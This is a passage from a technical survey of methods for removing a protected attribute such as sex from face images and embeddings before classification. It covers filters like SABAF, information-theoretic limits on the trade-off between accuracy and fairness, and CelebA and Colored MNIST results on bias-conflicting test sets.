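The filter reduced accuracy by less than a percentage point and narrowed the gap by about two-fifths, although the gap varied by more than two points between repeats. The embeddings were about as fair but less accurate. A developer can also inspect the filtered records to see what has changed. The filter made the relationship status "wife", which directly reveals sex, less common and left race mostly unchanged.

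However, a developer who knows the task may not need a filter. Quadrianto and colleagues also tested an earlier method that trains the classifier under an equal-opportunity constraint and leaves the records unchanged. It reached 85.0% accuracy with a gap of 1.8 points, better than the filter on both, though its solver failed to converge in four of ten repeats.

In their experiment on faces, Quadrianto and colleagues used CelebA's Attractive label as the target, a stand-in for being invited to a job interview "in the world of fame". They ran the experiment both on photographs and on the 38 labels other than Male and Attractive.

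| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | True positive rate, women | True positive rate, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 80.6% | 90.8% | 57.0% | 33.8 |
| Filtered, λ₂ = 1 | 79.4% | 85.2% | 61.4% | 23.8 |
| Filtered, λ₂ = 10, unbiased HSIC estimate | 80.2% | 84.3% | 65.6% | 18.7 |
| Original labels | 79.1% | 90.8% | 50.9% | 39.9 |
| Filtered labels | 75.9% | 87.2% | 74.8% | 12.4 |

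The best setting for photographs shrank the gap between men's and women's true positive rates by 15.1 points. Men's rate rose by 8.6 points and women's fell by 6.5, so more than two-fifths of the reduction came from recognising fewer of the women labelled attractive.

The filter mostly altered the eyes and lips. It coloured men's lips, and often those of women not wearing obvious lipstick. The change is easier to interpret in the experiment on labels, where the classifier correctly labelled 647 men attractive after filtering whom it had previously missed. The filter had added the label for heavy makeup to 641 of these men and the label for lipstick to 639, and had removed the label for five o'clock shadow from 215.

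The filter therefore reduced the gap largely by giving men features that the classifier associates with attractive women, rather than by hiding sex. The task loss allows this because it rewards any change that helps predict the target, including adding new cues. The same mechanism may explain a preliminary result on Diversity in Faces, another collection of faces, where the task was to assign people to one of seven age groups. After filtering, accuracy rose from 52.85% to 60.26%, and the equal-opportunity gap fell from 27.21 to 9.85 points. The filter was trained with the age labels, so it could have made age easier to see.

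### A filter for classifiers already in use

Both SABAF and the method of Quadrianto and colleagues require a new classifier trained on filtered images. *Through a fair looking-glass*, presented at a workshop of the AAAI conference in 2023, instead filters the images and leaves the existing classifiers unchanged. Its filter is a U-Net, an encoder-decoder network first developed to outline structures in medical images. The loss is

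L = (mean squared pixel error) + λ · HSIC(h₁(x̃), h₂(x̃)),

where h₁ and h₂ are the probabilities that a fixed classifier assigns to "attractive" and "male" for the rebuilt image x̃. The filter pays a penalty when the two probabilities vary together. It can avoid that penalty by changing the signs of attractiveness and leaving the person's sex obvious, so this loss protects one decision without necessarily hiding the attribute.

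The paper tested the filter on 26 CelebA labels, using a separate classifier for each, trained on the original photographs. Following Ramaswamy and colleagues, it sorted the labels into three groups: those that annotators applied inconsistently, those that they applied by different standards to women and men, such as Young, and all the others. The table gives two measures of unfairness and average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that is high when a classifier ranks true cases above the rest.

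| Labels | Average precision, before → after | Demographic-parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 0.667 → 0.618 | 0.147 → 0.097 | 0.186 → 0.124 |
| Dependent on sex | 0.790 → 0.732 | 0.255 → 0.146 | 0.243 → 0.172 |
| Independent of sex | 0.843 → 0.839 | 0.137 → 0.118 | 0.163 → 0.114 |

The filter barely reduced precision on labels that do not depend on sex. On labels that do, it lowered precision by 0.058 and reduced the parity gap by over two-fifths. The generated-image method of Ramaswamy and colleagues had higher precision on the sex-dependent labels (0.763), but its parity gap was still 0.233. In a separate series of short training runs, precision fell and both gaps narrowed as λ increased from 0.01 to 0.15.

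The U-Net was trained only to separate attractiveness from sex, but it also changed how often classifiers for other labels gave positive answers for women and men. The change tended to be larger for labels that depended more strongly on Attractive in the original data (correlation 0.757). Young, Big Nose, Pointy Nose, Oval Face and Arched Eyebrows changed a lot. The paper counts these changes as a benefit because most of the classifiers became fairer, though a developer who needs an accurate reading of one of these features might disagree.

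### Traits that nearly always go with one group

The U-Net's losses were concentrated on labels connected with sex. Some traits are so closely connected with sex that no filter can keep them and hide it. The clearest case in CelebA is heavy makeup, which appears on 66% of women and 0.28% of men.

A filter that preserved heavy makeup perfectly and erased every other sign of sex would still let an attacker guess sex with 83% accuracy on a set with equal numbers of men and women. The attacker would guess "woman" for every face with heavy makeup and "man" for every other face, which would be right for 66% of the women and 99.7% of the men. SABAF's recommended filter, which has to preserve many attributes at once, leaves the attacker with 84.74% accuracy.

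Information theory gives the same result for any attacker. Nothing computed from an image can contain more information about sex than the image does. If a classifier can reliably read makeup from the filtered image Z, then I(Z;A), the information Z contains about sex, is at least the mutual information between makeup and sex. In CelebA, makeup is nearly exclusive to one sex, so a filter that keeps it readable must leave at least about 0.41 of the 0.98 bits in the sex label. For blond hair, the minimum is only 0.08 bits.

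SABAF's results show that heavy makeup is a hard case. On a balanced test set, filtering raised accuracy from 62.00% to 76.82%. On the bias-conflicting half, men with heavy makeup and women without it, accuracy rose from 33.75% to 54.09%, barely better than guessing. These figures imply that after filtering, the classifier was right on nearly all the bias-aligned images. For blond hair, the gap after filtering was much smaller, with accuracy of about 94% on bias-aligned images and 85% on bias-conflicting ones. The makeup classifier probably still relied heavily on traces of sex, although the few men with this label may also be unusual or doubtful cases.

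Weaker connections matter too, because they add up. Annotators saw a big nose on 42% of men and 10% of women, bags under the eyes on 35% and 10%, and wavy hair on 14% and 45%. None of these reveals a person's sex alone, but a filter that keeps all of them also keeps whatever they reveal together. Martinsson and colleagues had the same problem in reverse when their edits to lipstick also changed apparent sex.

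The correlation can also be useful when nobody has recorded the protected attribute. In *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use other labels in its place. They train a classifier for a target such as attractiveness and measure how unevenly it performs across labels such as Big Nose. They then choose n labels that show the largest differences and are statistically independent of one another, and combine them with the target to form 2ⁿ⁺¹ classes. A new network learns features that keep these classes well apart, which makes it harder for the network to treat a big nose as evidence about attractiveness. On CelebA and another face dataset, they report significantly less bias by sex and age, which they used only for evaluation. The approach depends partly on luck, since labels that happen to be unrelated to the protected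 attribute would give no protection.

### Estimating the best possible trade-off

If some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, a developer needs to know how much of the total loss comes from the data and how much from the filter. Simple arithmetic gives part of the answer. In the earlier example of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, a perfect classifier labels 24% of the women and 2% of the men blond, which violates demographic parity by 22 percentage points. Each error moves one group's rate by a tenth of a point, so parity requires at least 220 errors, and accuracy cannot exceed 89%. If the gap is only halved, to 11 points, accuracy can reach 94.5%. For heavy makeup, with CelebA's rates in two groups of equal size, the highest accuracy at parity is 67%.

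Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, studied this conflict in general and showed that any method that enforces demographic parity faces a lower limit on the groups' combined error. They also found that if the best decision rule is similar in every group, learning fair representations helps to bring the groups' error rates closer together.

The accuracy lost by making a classifier fair depends on the definition of fairness and on the test set. A perfect classifier has a true positive rate of 100% in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity without making any errors. It also satisfies parity if every combination of sex and hair colour is equally common in the test set. SABAF's accuracy could therefore rise on balanced test sets even if removing the sensitive attribute lowers accuracy on data with CelebA's original proportions.

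Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024), in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, use this reasoning to assess models. They plot each classifier by its utility, such as accuracy, and its unfairness, and define two frontiers on that plot. The *label-space trade-off* is the best anyone could do with perfect knowledge of the target and the protected attribute, as in the example of the 2,000 people. The *data-space trade-off* is the best a model can do from the images available. It can be worse because a photograph may not show the target clearly, or because removing the protected attribute also removes useful evidence. Results between the two frontiers might become possible with additional data.

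To find the data-space frontier, one looks for the encoder f that minimises

(1 − λ) · (error in predicting Y from f(X)) + λ · Dep(f(X), A | Y),

where Dep measures statistical dependence. Conditioning on Y gives equalized odds, conditioning on positive cases gives equal opportunity, and leaving the condition out gives demographic parity. At λ = 0 only utility counts, and as λ approaches 1 fairness takes over. Each value gives one point on the curve.

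Dehdashtian and colleagues found adversarial training unstable and often unable to reach the whole curve, so their estimator, U-FaTE, uses a dependence measure similar to HSIC. One network extracts features from the images. A solver then directly calculates which transformation of those features depends most on the target and least on the protected attribute. An ordinary classifier trains on the transformed features, and its accuracy and unfairness give the point on the plot.

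The researchers used the estimated frontiers to assess existing fairness methods and the representations produced by more than 1,000 pre-trained models, and most fell far short of what the estimates showed was achievable. Much of the loss in current systems therefore seems to come from the methods. But the estimated frontier also comes from a trained model, so the true one may lie further out. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, suggests using the estimates to choose between pre-trained models and to judge how far fine-tuning could still improve one.

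These estimates apply to one target at a time. A target-agnostic filter has to use the same level of removal for every task, even though tasks such as blond hair and heavy makeup have very different frontiers.

### Giving the overlap its own code

Researchers working on *disentanglement* try to divide an image's embedding into separate parts, such as one for the target and one for the protected attribute. A developer could then discard the protected attribute's part. This fails when the attributes are correlated, because a feature such as makeup would belong in both parts.

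Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CAD-VAE*, add a part for what the two have in common. Their model is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into random codes and rebuilds them, and it uses four codes:

| Code | Intended content |
|---|---|
| z_Y | what concerns only the target |
| z_S | what concerns only the protected attribute |
| z_R | what the two share |
| z_X | everything else |

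One classifier predicts the target from z_Y and z_R, and another predicts the protected attribute from z_S and z_R. Two opposing classifiers try to predict the protected attribute from z_Y alone and the target from z_S alone, and the encoder learns to make their predictions uncertain. This minimises the dependence that remains between the target and protected-attribute predictions once z_R is known, so makeup can still link the target to sex as long as z_R encodes it. A further loss stops z_R from encoding all the information about both attributes, which would leave none in z_Y and z_S.

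Ma and colleagues tested what the codes contain by swapping them between photographs, with smiling as the target and sex as the protected attribute. When they replaced both z_S and z_R with those of a person of the other sex, the new image gained makeup or a moustache to match, although no one had specified that these traits go with sex. When they changed z_R gradually, the makeup or moustache also appeared gradually.

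CAD-VAE predicted smiles on CelebA with 93.9% accuracy and an equalized-odds gap of 0.021. Among six earlier methods, the highest accuracy was 91.9% and the smallest gap was 0.034. CAD-VAE's demographic-parity gap was 0.065, compared with 0.051 for an earlier method that was ten points less accurate. Smiles are comparatively easy to predict. In a harder test on coloured digits with a 95% colour bias, CAD-VAE's accuracy was 86.7%, six points above the next-best method, but its equalized-odds gap was still 0.141.

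CAD-VAE isolates the overlap in z_R but does not remove it. During training, the target classifier receives z_R, including any information about sex that it contains. Leaving z_R out would protect the sensitive attribute better, but a makeup detector would lose much of its evidence. CAD-VAE also needs target labels, so it is not target-agnostic.

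## The limit set by bias in the training data

The more strongly the protected attribute determines the target in the training data, the more information about the target a filter must lose to hide that attribute completely. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023) expressed this as an inequality in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks* and later designed SABAF in response.

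### The inequality and its proof

For any target Y, protected attribute A and filtered image or embedding Z,

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;A) + H(Y|A).

When the target Y is blond hair and the attribute A is sex, I(Z;Y) is how much information the filtered image Z contains about hair colour, and I(Z;A) is how much it contains about sex. I(Z;Y) limits how well a classifier that receives only Z can perform. H(Y|A) is the uncertainty about hair colour that remains once sex is known, and it is smallest when the bias is strongest.

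The proof is short. Z shares at least as much information with hair colour and sex together as it does with hair colour alone:

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;A,Y).

The right-hand side splits into the information about sex and the further information about hair colour for someone who already knows the sex:

I(Z;A,Y) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;Y|A).

The last term cannot exceed H(Y|A), because Z cannot remove more uncertainty about Y than remains once A is known. Replacing the term with H(Y|A) gives the inequality. The proof does not depend on images or neural networks, so the limit applies to every possible filter.

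In the extreme case where the training images show only blond women and non-blond men, H(Y|A) is zero and the inequality becomes I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;A). A filter that removes all information about sex from these images also removes all information about hair colour, so a classifier can only guess the hair colour.

The inequality limits performance but does not promise any. A filter that returns a blank image has I(Z;Y) = 0 however weak the bias is. Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*, derive the same limit from an exact equation that shows where the shortfall comes from:

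I(Z;Y) = I(Z;A) + H(Y|A) − H(Y|Z,A) − I(Z;A|Y).

H(Y|Z,A) is the uncertainty about hair colour that remains given both the filtered image and the sex label. It is large if the filter blurs the hair. I(Z;A|Y) is the information about sex that the filtered image provides beyond what hair colour does. Visible stubble, for example, adds to I(Z;A) and so raises the limit, but it adds about as much to I(Z;A|Y), so it doesn't help the classifier predict hair colour.

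Sometimes a filter can reach the limit. Suppose the target is a digit from 0 to 9, all equally common, and the protected attribute is whether the digit is even. A filter could report only which pair the digit belongs to: 0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on. Each pair contains one even and one odd digit, so the report reveals nothing about the attribute, but it narrows ten possibilities to two. The information it gives about the digit is exactly H(Y|A), the amount needed to identify the digit once we know whether it is even. Zamani and colleagues prove that a filter can reach the limit whenever the target determines the attribute, as it does here, provided that the designer can use both labels and does not have to compress the data too much.

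### Blond hair and heavy makeup

In CelebA, hair colour doesn't determine sex. Women make up 58.3% of the images and 24% of them are blond, while men make up 41.7% and 2% of them are blond. The entropy of a 24% chance is 0.551 nats and that of a 2% chance is 0.098 nats, so

H(Y|A) = 0.583 × 0.551 + 0.417 × 0.098 = 0.36 nats,

the figure that Li and colleagues report. For heavy makeup, with rates of 66% and 0.28%, the same calculation gives

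H(Y|A) = 0.583 × 0.641 + 0.417 × 0.019 = 0.38 nats.

Measured by H(Y|A), heavy makeup misleadingly appears to have a slightly weaker bias than blond hair. H(Y|A) is high for makeup because knowing that someone is a woman leaves a lot of doubt about whether she is wearing it, but there was even more doubt before her sex was known. A fairer comparison uses the mutual information between the two labels, I(Y;A), which is about 0.06 nats (0.08 bits) for blond hair and 0.29 nats (0.41 bits) for makeup. H(Y|A) can also make bias appear where there is none. If a disease affects 1% of women and 1% of men, H(Y|A) is only 0.06 nats, close to the extreme case, although sex and the disease are unrelated.

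H(Y|A) also overstates how much information about Y a perfect filter could keep. Zamani and colleagues give a tighter limit for filters that leave no information about sex, which is used to derive the last row of this table.

| Nats | Blond hair | Heavy makeup |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the target | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Uncertainty left once sex is known | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Information that sex and target share | 0.06 | 0.29 |
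| Most that Z can reveal about the target with no trace of sex | 0.27 | 0.22 |

A perfect filter could therefore keep about 65% of the information about blond hair but only 33% of the information about makeup.

A small example shows why the figure for hair is 0.27. Suppose a designer knows everyone's sex and hair colour and replaces each photograph with one of three codes.

| Code | Women | Men |
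|---|---|---|
| "Blond" | 2%, all blond | 2%, all blond |
| "Unclear" | 22%, all blond | 22%, none blond |
| "Not blond" | 76%, none blond | 76%, none blond |

Each code is equally common among women and men, so it gives no information about sex, but 22% of people receive a code that leaves their hair colour uncertain. Of these people, 58% are blond, which leaves 0.68 nats of uncertainty about each person's hair colour. The codes therefore keep 0.42 − 0.22 × 0.68 = 0.27 nats of information about hair colour. By the tighter limit, no other set of codes can keep more without giving information about sex.

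Filtering also causes errors. A classifier that treats "unclear" as "not blond" mislabels 22% of all women and no men. No classifier that satisfies demographic parity can have a lower total, because *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* shows that the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates, here 22 percentage points. If attribute and target coincide, the minimum is 100 points. Giving everyone the same answer reaches it, because that answer is right for everyone in one group and wrong for everyone in the other.

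The designer in this example needs to know each person's sex in order to hide it, and cannot produce the three codes from hair colour alone. In CelebA, 94% of blond people are women, compared with 52% of the others, so any code that is more common among blond people is also more common among women. A designer who sees only hair colour must therefore reveal zero nats about it to reveal nothing about sex, even though H(Y|A) is still 0.36 nats. Zamani and colleagues describe a general class of such cases. A filter for photographs has an advantage, because a face usually shows both sex and hair colour.

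A developer can also accept a little leakage. A filter that outputs only the hair label keeps all 0.42 nats about hair, 0.15 more than the three codes, in exchange for leaking 0.06 nats about sex. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) plots each filter as a point, with I(Z;Y) on one axis and I(Z;A) on the other. In the ideal corner, Z contains everything about the target and nothing about the attribute, but filters generally can't reach this corner when the target and attribute are dependent. The paper also proves that the reachable points form a convex region, because a developer can apply one filter to a random share of the images and another to the rest. For hair, every compromise on the straight line between the three codes and the hair label is therefore possible in principle.

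### Digits tinted by class

Li and colleagues tested how quickly real methods fail as the bias approaches the extreme case. They used 50,000 training images from Colored MNIST, in which each digit has its own colour, with random variation around it from image to image. They reduced the variance in steps from 0.05, where colour is a useful but unreliable guide to the digit, to 0, where it identifies the digit exactly. The 10,000 test images had random colours, so a network that relied on colour would do badly on them. They trained every method 15 times at each level of variance.

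Earlier papers had reported results only for variances between 0.02 and 0.05, where all the methods clearly beat an ordinary classifier. As the variance fell below 0.02, the methods lost this advantage one after another. The table gives each method's *breaking point*, the largest variance at which Li and colleagues no longer counted the method as better than the ordinary classifier.

| Method | How it limits information about colour | Breaking point |
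|---|---|---|
| EnD | Pushes apart the features of images with the same colour | 0.012 |
| LNL | Penalises mutual information between features and colour | 0.009 |
| BackMI | Same penalty, estimated with a network like SABAF's T | 0.007 |
| CSAD | Penalises mutual information between digit features and colour features | 0.002 |
| SABAF | Filters the image before classification | 0.001 |

SABAF lasts longest, but CSAD fails only one step earlier. At zero variance, every method in the table performs close to chance. EnD and LNL perform similarly in the range that earlier papers covered, so those results did not indicate that one would fail sooner than the other.

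These breaking points may overstate how well the methods work. The statistical test starts from the hypothesis that a method beats the ordinary classifier and rejects it only if the 15 runs provide enough evidence against it, so a method with inconclusive results still counts as working.

The inequality explains these failures only indirectly. In the test images, colour is independent of the digit, so H(Y|A) equals the full uncertainty about the digit, 2.30 nats, and the inequality sets no useful limit. The limit applies to the training images, from which a method has to learn what to remove and what to keep. If each digit always appears in its own colour, no training image shows whether the labels refer to the digit or the colour.

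Li and colleagues repeated the test on CelebA with 18 training sets. Each contains the same 89,754 bias-aligned photographs, of blond women and non-blond men, and a different number of bias-conflicting ones. Adding 1,387 blond men and 1,387 non-blond women, together 3% of the resulting set, raises H(Y|A) from 0 to 0.13 nats, over a third of its value in the original data. All the methods again did worse as the bias grew stronger. Li and colleagues also estimated the terms of the inequality for each method and found that it always held. Because the inequality is a theorem, this result is mainly a check on their estimates.

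They warn against using such methods on small datasets, which can lack a rare combination of attributes by chance. For example, a random sample of 50 men from CelebA has about a one-in-three chance of including no blond men.

### When the two labels coincide

In the most biased CelebA set, every woman is blond and no man is. The sex label and the hair label are then the same label under two names, so for any filter

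I(Z;A) = I(Z;Y).

This makes I(Z;A) hard to interpret when somebody measures it on that training set, as Li and colleagues did.

| I(Z;A) on the most biased training set, in nats | CelebA | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Six existing methods | 0.55 to 0.57 | 0.69 |
| SABAF | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| SABAF with auxiliary data | 0.45 to 0.47 | 0.45 |

Adult is the table of census records, and the target here is income. In both datasets, the value for the ordinary classifier equals the full entropy of the sex label, so its features reveal sex completely. None of the methods changes this value much without auxiliary data.

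With auxiliary data, the figure for CelebA falls by about a fifth. This could mean that the filter removed information about sex or that it simply damaged the hair, because information about hair colour in the same images must have fallen by the same amount. Only images in which the two labels differ can separate these explanations, and on those images SABAF's accuracy for blond hair did rise, from about 32% to 48%.

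Even an ideal filter would look useless by this measure. Such a filter might turn every digit in Colored MNIST grey and leave its shape intact. If every zero in the most biased training set was red, for example, the shape of a grey zero still reveals the original colour, and I(Z;A) stays at its maximum of 2.30 nats. Training a filter to lower I(Z;A) on this set would therefore push it towards damaging the shapes. On images with random colours, I(Z;A) for the same grey filter is zero.

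### Auxiliary data

A filter can learn this distinction only from examples outside the biased training set. Li and colleagues formalise the idea as a "Universal distribution", a joint distribution of images, targets and attributes in which H(Y|A) is greater than zero. They show that without one, no method can both remove the attribute completely and perform as well as possible. The inequality implies that if H(Y|A) is zero everywhere, a filter with I(Z;A) = 0 also has I(Z;Y) = 0, so a filter that leaves the image unchanged would predict the target better.

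The formal definition also requires the auxiliary images to have the same distribution as the original ones. Taken literally, this is too strict, because if each image shows both a person's sex and hair colour, the same images will always contain the same combinations of the two. In practice, Li and colleagues add new images that contain the missing combinations.

Auxiliary data must exist for a network to learn to separate sex from hair colour, but its existence does not guarantee that a particular network will do so. It guarantees only that the two attributes are different things. The condition also does not require the missing combinations to occur often. One blond man among a million photographs would satisfy it, but a filter would learn almost nothing from that one example.

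The auxiliary images need no hair labels, because none of SABAF's losses uses the target label. If the auxiliary data include blond men, the reconstruction loss penalises the filter for losing their hair colour, even without a label for it. The mutual-information loss penalises the filter for keeping hair colour only as far as it reveals sex, which it now does less because some men are blond. Methods that remove the sensitive attribute within a classifier also need the target label, so they cannot use these images directly.

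For CelebA, Li and colleagues added new images to the biased training set, either from FFHQ, a collection of face photographs from the web, or from an image generator. A filter trained on the new images alone performed worse, perhaps because the FFHQ photographs differ from CelebA's in other ways and the generated faces were of lower quality. For Adult, they used a version of the census data with a balanced mix of sex and income, and removed the income labels.

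Another version uses no labels for the extra images. It trains an encoder to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same photograph and different embeddings to different photographs. This lowered I(Z;A) on the most biased CelebA set from 0.56 nats to 0.50 or 0.51, a smaller reduction than SABAF achieved with sex labels.

Much of SABAF's advantage over other methods comes from its access to these additional images. Li and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the biased data, used it to guess hair labels for FFHQ, and gave the labelled images to every method. The guesses are poor because the classifier learned to treat sex as hair colour. Even so, the remaining information, I(Z;A), fell to 0.39 nats for the three best existing methods and 0.38 for SABAF, so the choice of method made little difference.

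Bias in the auxiliary data weakens the filter. In another Colored MNIST test, Li and colleagues kept the main training set at the extreme level of bias and gradually made colour more predictive of the digit in the auxiliary set. SABAF beat the ordinary classifier as long as the auxiliary data had moderately varied colours, but its advantage shrank as the bias increased. The inequality applies to the auxiliary data too, so if colour nearly determines the digit there, removing colour also removes most of the information about the digit. FFHQ helped without being balanced, but Li and colleagues suspect it shares some of CelebA's bias.

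The outside knowledge can also come from a pretrained model. *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) starts with training sets that contain no bias-conflicting images. A vision-language model lists keywords for each image, and a statistical test selects the keyword that is most informative about each class. For BFFHQ, a set of faces in which the young people are women and the old people are men, the test selects "woman" for young and "man" for old. An image editor then follows instructions such as turning a young woman into a young man or an old woman, and an ordinary classifier trains on both the originals and the edited copies.

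On Colored MNIST, eight methods without such help correctly classified less than 3% of bias-conflicting images, far worse than guessing, because they relied on colour. BiasEdit reached 91%. When Seo and colleagues cut the enlarged set back to its original size, average accuracy on aligned and conflicting images fell only from 94.0% to 92.7%, so the extra images were not the main reason for the improvement. The editor's training data presumably included many combinations of colour, shape, age and sex, so the editor supplied the examples that the biased set lacked.

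Seo and colleagues also show that outside knowledge does not always help. They described each BFFHQ image in words, changed the age or sex in the description, and had a different model generate a new picture from the text. Adding these pictures lowered average accuracy from 68.6% to 62.0%, while adding edited photographs raised it to 80.7%. A text description leaves out details such as pose and camera angle, so the generated pictures differed from the originals in more than age and sex.

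### No guarantee for every population and task

A filter that works on one collection of faces may fail on another. In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) consider a data owner who wants to release embeddings that make every later classifier fair, even if its builder wants to discriminate. They prove that no useful embedding can guarantee this for every population.

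For demographic parity, the proof works by choosing the population. If a classifier gives some people a positive answer and others a negative one, there must be a positive answer in one group and a negative answer in the other. For example, if the classifier calls some women blond and some men not blond, then in a population made up only of those women and men, every woman receives a positive answer and no man does. This is the largest possible violation of demographic parity, and it occurs without any change to the classifier or the filter. An embedding can prevent it only by being the same for everyone, which would make the embedding useless.

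Real populations are rarely so extreme, but they do change. Lechner and colleagues give the example of two jobs that require similar skills but attract different applicants. If the change affects women and men differently, a classifier with equal positive rates for one job may have unequal rates for the other.

This result is compatible with the inequality, which concerns a single population. There, a target-agnostic filter with I(Z;A) = 0 would guarantee demographic parity for all tasks at once, although H(Y|A) would limit its usefulness for each. Lechner and colleagues agree that this is possible when the designer has access to the population on which fairness is measured, and they argue that earlier papers reported success because the filters' designers had this access. Their proof constructs a population in which the classifier's answer and the person's sex coincide, which is the extreme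 case of the inequality.

For equalized odds, the difficulty remains even if the population never changes. Suppose an embedding allows perfect classifiers for both blond hair and heavy makeup. Someone could use the makeup classifier to "predict" blond hair. Equalized odds for hair would then require blond men to wear heavy makeup as often as blond women, and non-blond men as often as non-blond women. Using the hair classifier to predict makeup adds the same requirement with hair and makeup swapped. Lechner and colleagues prove that, for two genuinely different tasks, these conditions can all hold only if women and men have equal rates of both blond hair and makeup. In CelebA, both rates differ between women and men. The theorem assumes a malicious user and perfect accuracy on both tasks, so it does not rule out an embedding that is approximately fair for a user who wants accurate predictions.

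The warning about changing populations applies to SABAF with auxiliary data, because its filter learns from one mixture of images and then processes another. Suppose the filter learned to remove sex perfectly while keeping hair colour intact, using a mixture in which the two were unrelated. On CelebA, hair colour in the filtered images would still reveal 0.06 nats of information about sex, and on the set of blond women and non-blond men it would reveal sex completely. A developer therefore has to measure leakage on the population whose images the classifier will process, and measure it again when that population changes.

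## Testing on images that go against the bias

Developers usually test a classifier on a random sample from the same collection as its training images. The sample has the same bias as the training set, so a classifier that has learned the protected attribute instead of the target can do very well on it. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary network to recognise digits in a version of Colored MNIST where 99.5% of the training images had the usual colour for their digit. The network recognised practically all of the digits that had their usual colour, but only 28.15% of those that had an unusual one. On a test set with the same mix of colours as the training set, its accuracy would have been about 99.6%.

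### Origins of the split

Nam and colleagues call an image bias-aligned if a rule the classifier should not learn, such as "red means zero", would classify it correctly. Their unbiased test set has the same number of images for each combination of target and attribute. They remove the bias-aligned images from this set to get the conflicting test set.

Ten digits and ten colours give 100 combinations, of which ten are aligned with the bias, so 90% of the unbiased digit test set is bias-conflicting. For faces, with two sexes and two hair colours, the share is half. A classifier that uses only the protected attribute therefore scores 10% on the unbiased digits and 50% on the unbiased faces. It scores zero on the bias-conflicting images in both cases, which makes that score easier to interpret.

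Nam and colleagues also found that a bias does harm only if the attribute is easier to learn than the target. When 99% of the training images were aligned, a network trained to recognise digits classified 50.34% of the unbiased test set correctly. A network trained on the same images to identify colour was correct on 99.97%. In the training images, a digit's shape predicted its colour as well as the colour predicted the digit, but a network can learn colour directly without relying on shape.

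Two earlier papers developed tests of this kind for faces, using photographs of actors from the film website IMDb, in which the women tend to be younger than the men. *Turning a Blind Eye* (2018) describes a test set with equal numbers of women and men in each age category. *Learning Not to Learn* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) also changes the training data to make the bias as strong as possible. It uses two training sets: EB1, which contains women under 30 and men of 40 or over, and EB2, which contains women of 40 or over and men under 30. Age completely determines sex within each set, but the relationship is reversed between them, so researchers can train a classifier on either set and test it on the other.

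The labels in this collection are unreliable, so Kim and colleagues kept only the photographs for which a separate network's estimates of age and sex agreed with the labels. This left 112,340 of the 460,723 photographs. It probably also made the test easier, because it removed faces whose age or sex is hard for a network to estimate.

### The CelebA test sets

For CelebA, Li and colleagues use two main training sets and two test sets, with blond hair as the target and sex as the protected attribute.

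| Set | Images | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Original training set | 162,770 | all four groups |
| Extreme training set | 89,754 | blond women and non-blond men only |
| Unbiased test set | 720 | 180 from each group |
| Conflicting test set | 360 | 180 blond men and 180 non-blond women |

The extreme set leaves out 71,629 non-blond women and 1,387 blond men. The unbiased test set is small because CelebA's test images show only 180 blond men, and the other three groups have to match that number.

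Li and colleagues report accuracy on the unbiased set and on its conflicting half. Accuracy on the aligned half follows from these two figures:

aligned = 2 × unbiased − conflicting.

An ordinary classifier trained on the extreme set scored 66.11% on the unbiased images and 33.89% on the conflicting half of them, so it was right on 2 × 66.11 − 33.89 = 98.33% of the aligned half. The unbiased score alone doesn't show that the classifier was almost always right when hair and sex agreed and wrong about two times in three when they did not.

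### Blond hair

The table shows accuracy on the 360 conflicting images. The last two rows are for filters also trained on auxiliary data, either FFHQ photographs or faces from an image generator.

| Method | Extreme training set | Original training set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 33.89% | 52.52% |
| SABAF alone | 32.22% | 85.29% |
| SABAF with FFHQ | 47.17% | 88.06% |
| SABAF with generated faces | 48.06% | 88.72% |

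Under extreme bias, the filter alone does not help, as expected when sex and hair colour always coincide in the training set. Auxiliary data raises accuracy on these images by 13 to 14 points, but it remains below 50%. The classifier is still right on about 95% of the aligned images, so it is not guessing. When sex and hair colour indicate different answers, its prediction still matches sex about half the time.

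On the original training set, the filter alone raises accuracy on conflicting images by almost 33 points. Accuracy on aligned images falls from 99.3% to 94.3%, and to 91.3% with generated faces. Some loss is expected, since the classifier can no longer use sex, which always predicted the correct label on those images.

Li and colleagues also tested intermediate levels of bias and reported the area under each method's accuracy curve. Dividing these areas by the width of the range gives an average accuracy on images that go against the bias of about 49% for the ordinary classifier, 68% for the best of six existing methods, 70% for SABAF alone and 74% for SABAF with generated faces. The filter therefore improves much less on the best existing method than on the ordinary classifier.

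Methods that add generated images to the training set are the closest competitors.

| Method | Extreme training set | Original training set |
|---|---|---|
| CGN | 31.46% | 79.81% |
| CAMEL | 32.81% | 82.67% |
| GAN-Debiasing (Ramaswamy and colleagues) | 32.18% | 85.27% |
| BiaSwap | 33.67% | 85.45% |
| SABAF alone | 32.22% | 85.29% |

Without auxiliary data, the filter does no better on conflicting images than the two best image-generating methods, but it is more practical. Those methods double the size of the classifier's training set and require new work for each target, while SABAF needs only one filter, which took about 26 hours to train on one graphics card. With auxiliary data, SABAF does about three points better than those methods, but they did not use that data.

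### Giving every method the same extra images

To separate the filter's effect from that of the extra data, Li and colleagues trained every method on the extreme set plus the FFHQ photographs, using a biased classifier's predictions as hair labels.

| Method | Without FFHQ | With FFHQ and machine-made labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 33.89% | 35.25% |
| LNL | 29.72% | 40.56% |
| EnD | 31.34% | 42.85% |
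| LfF | 30.45% | 45.54% |
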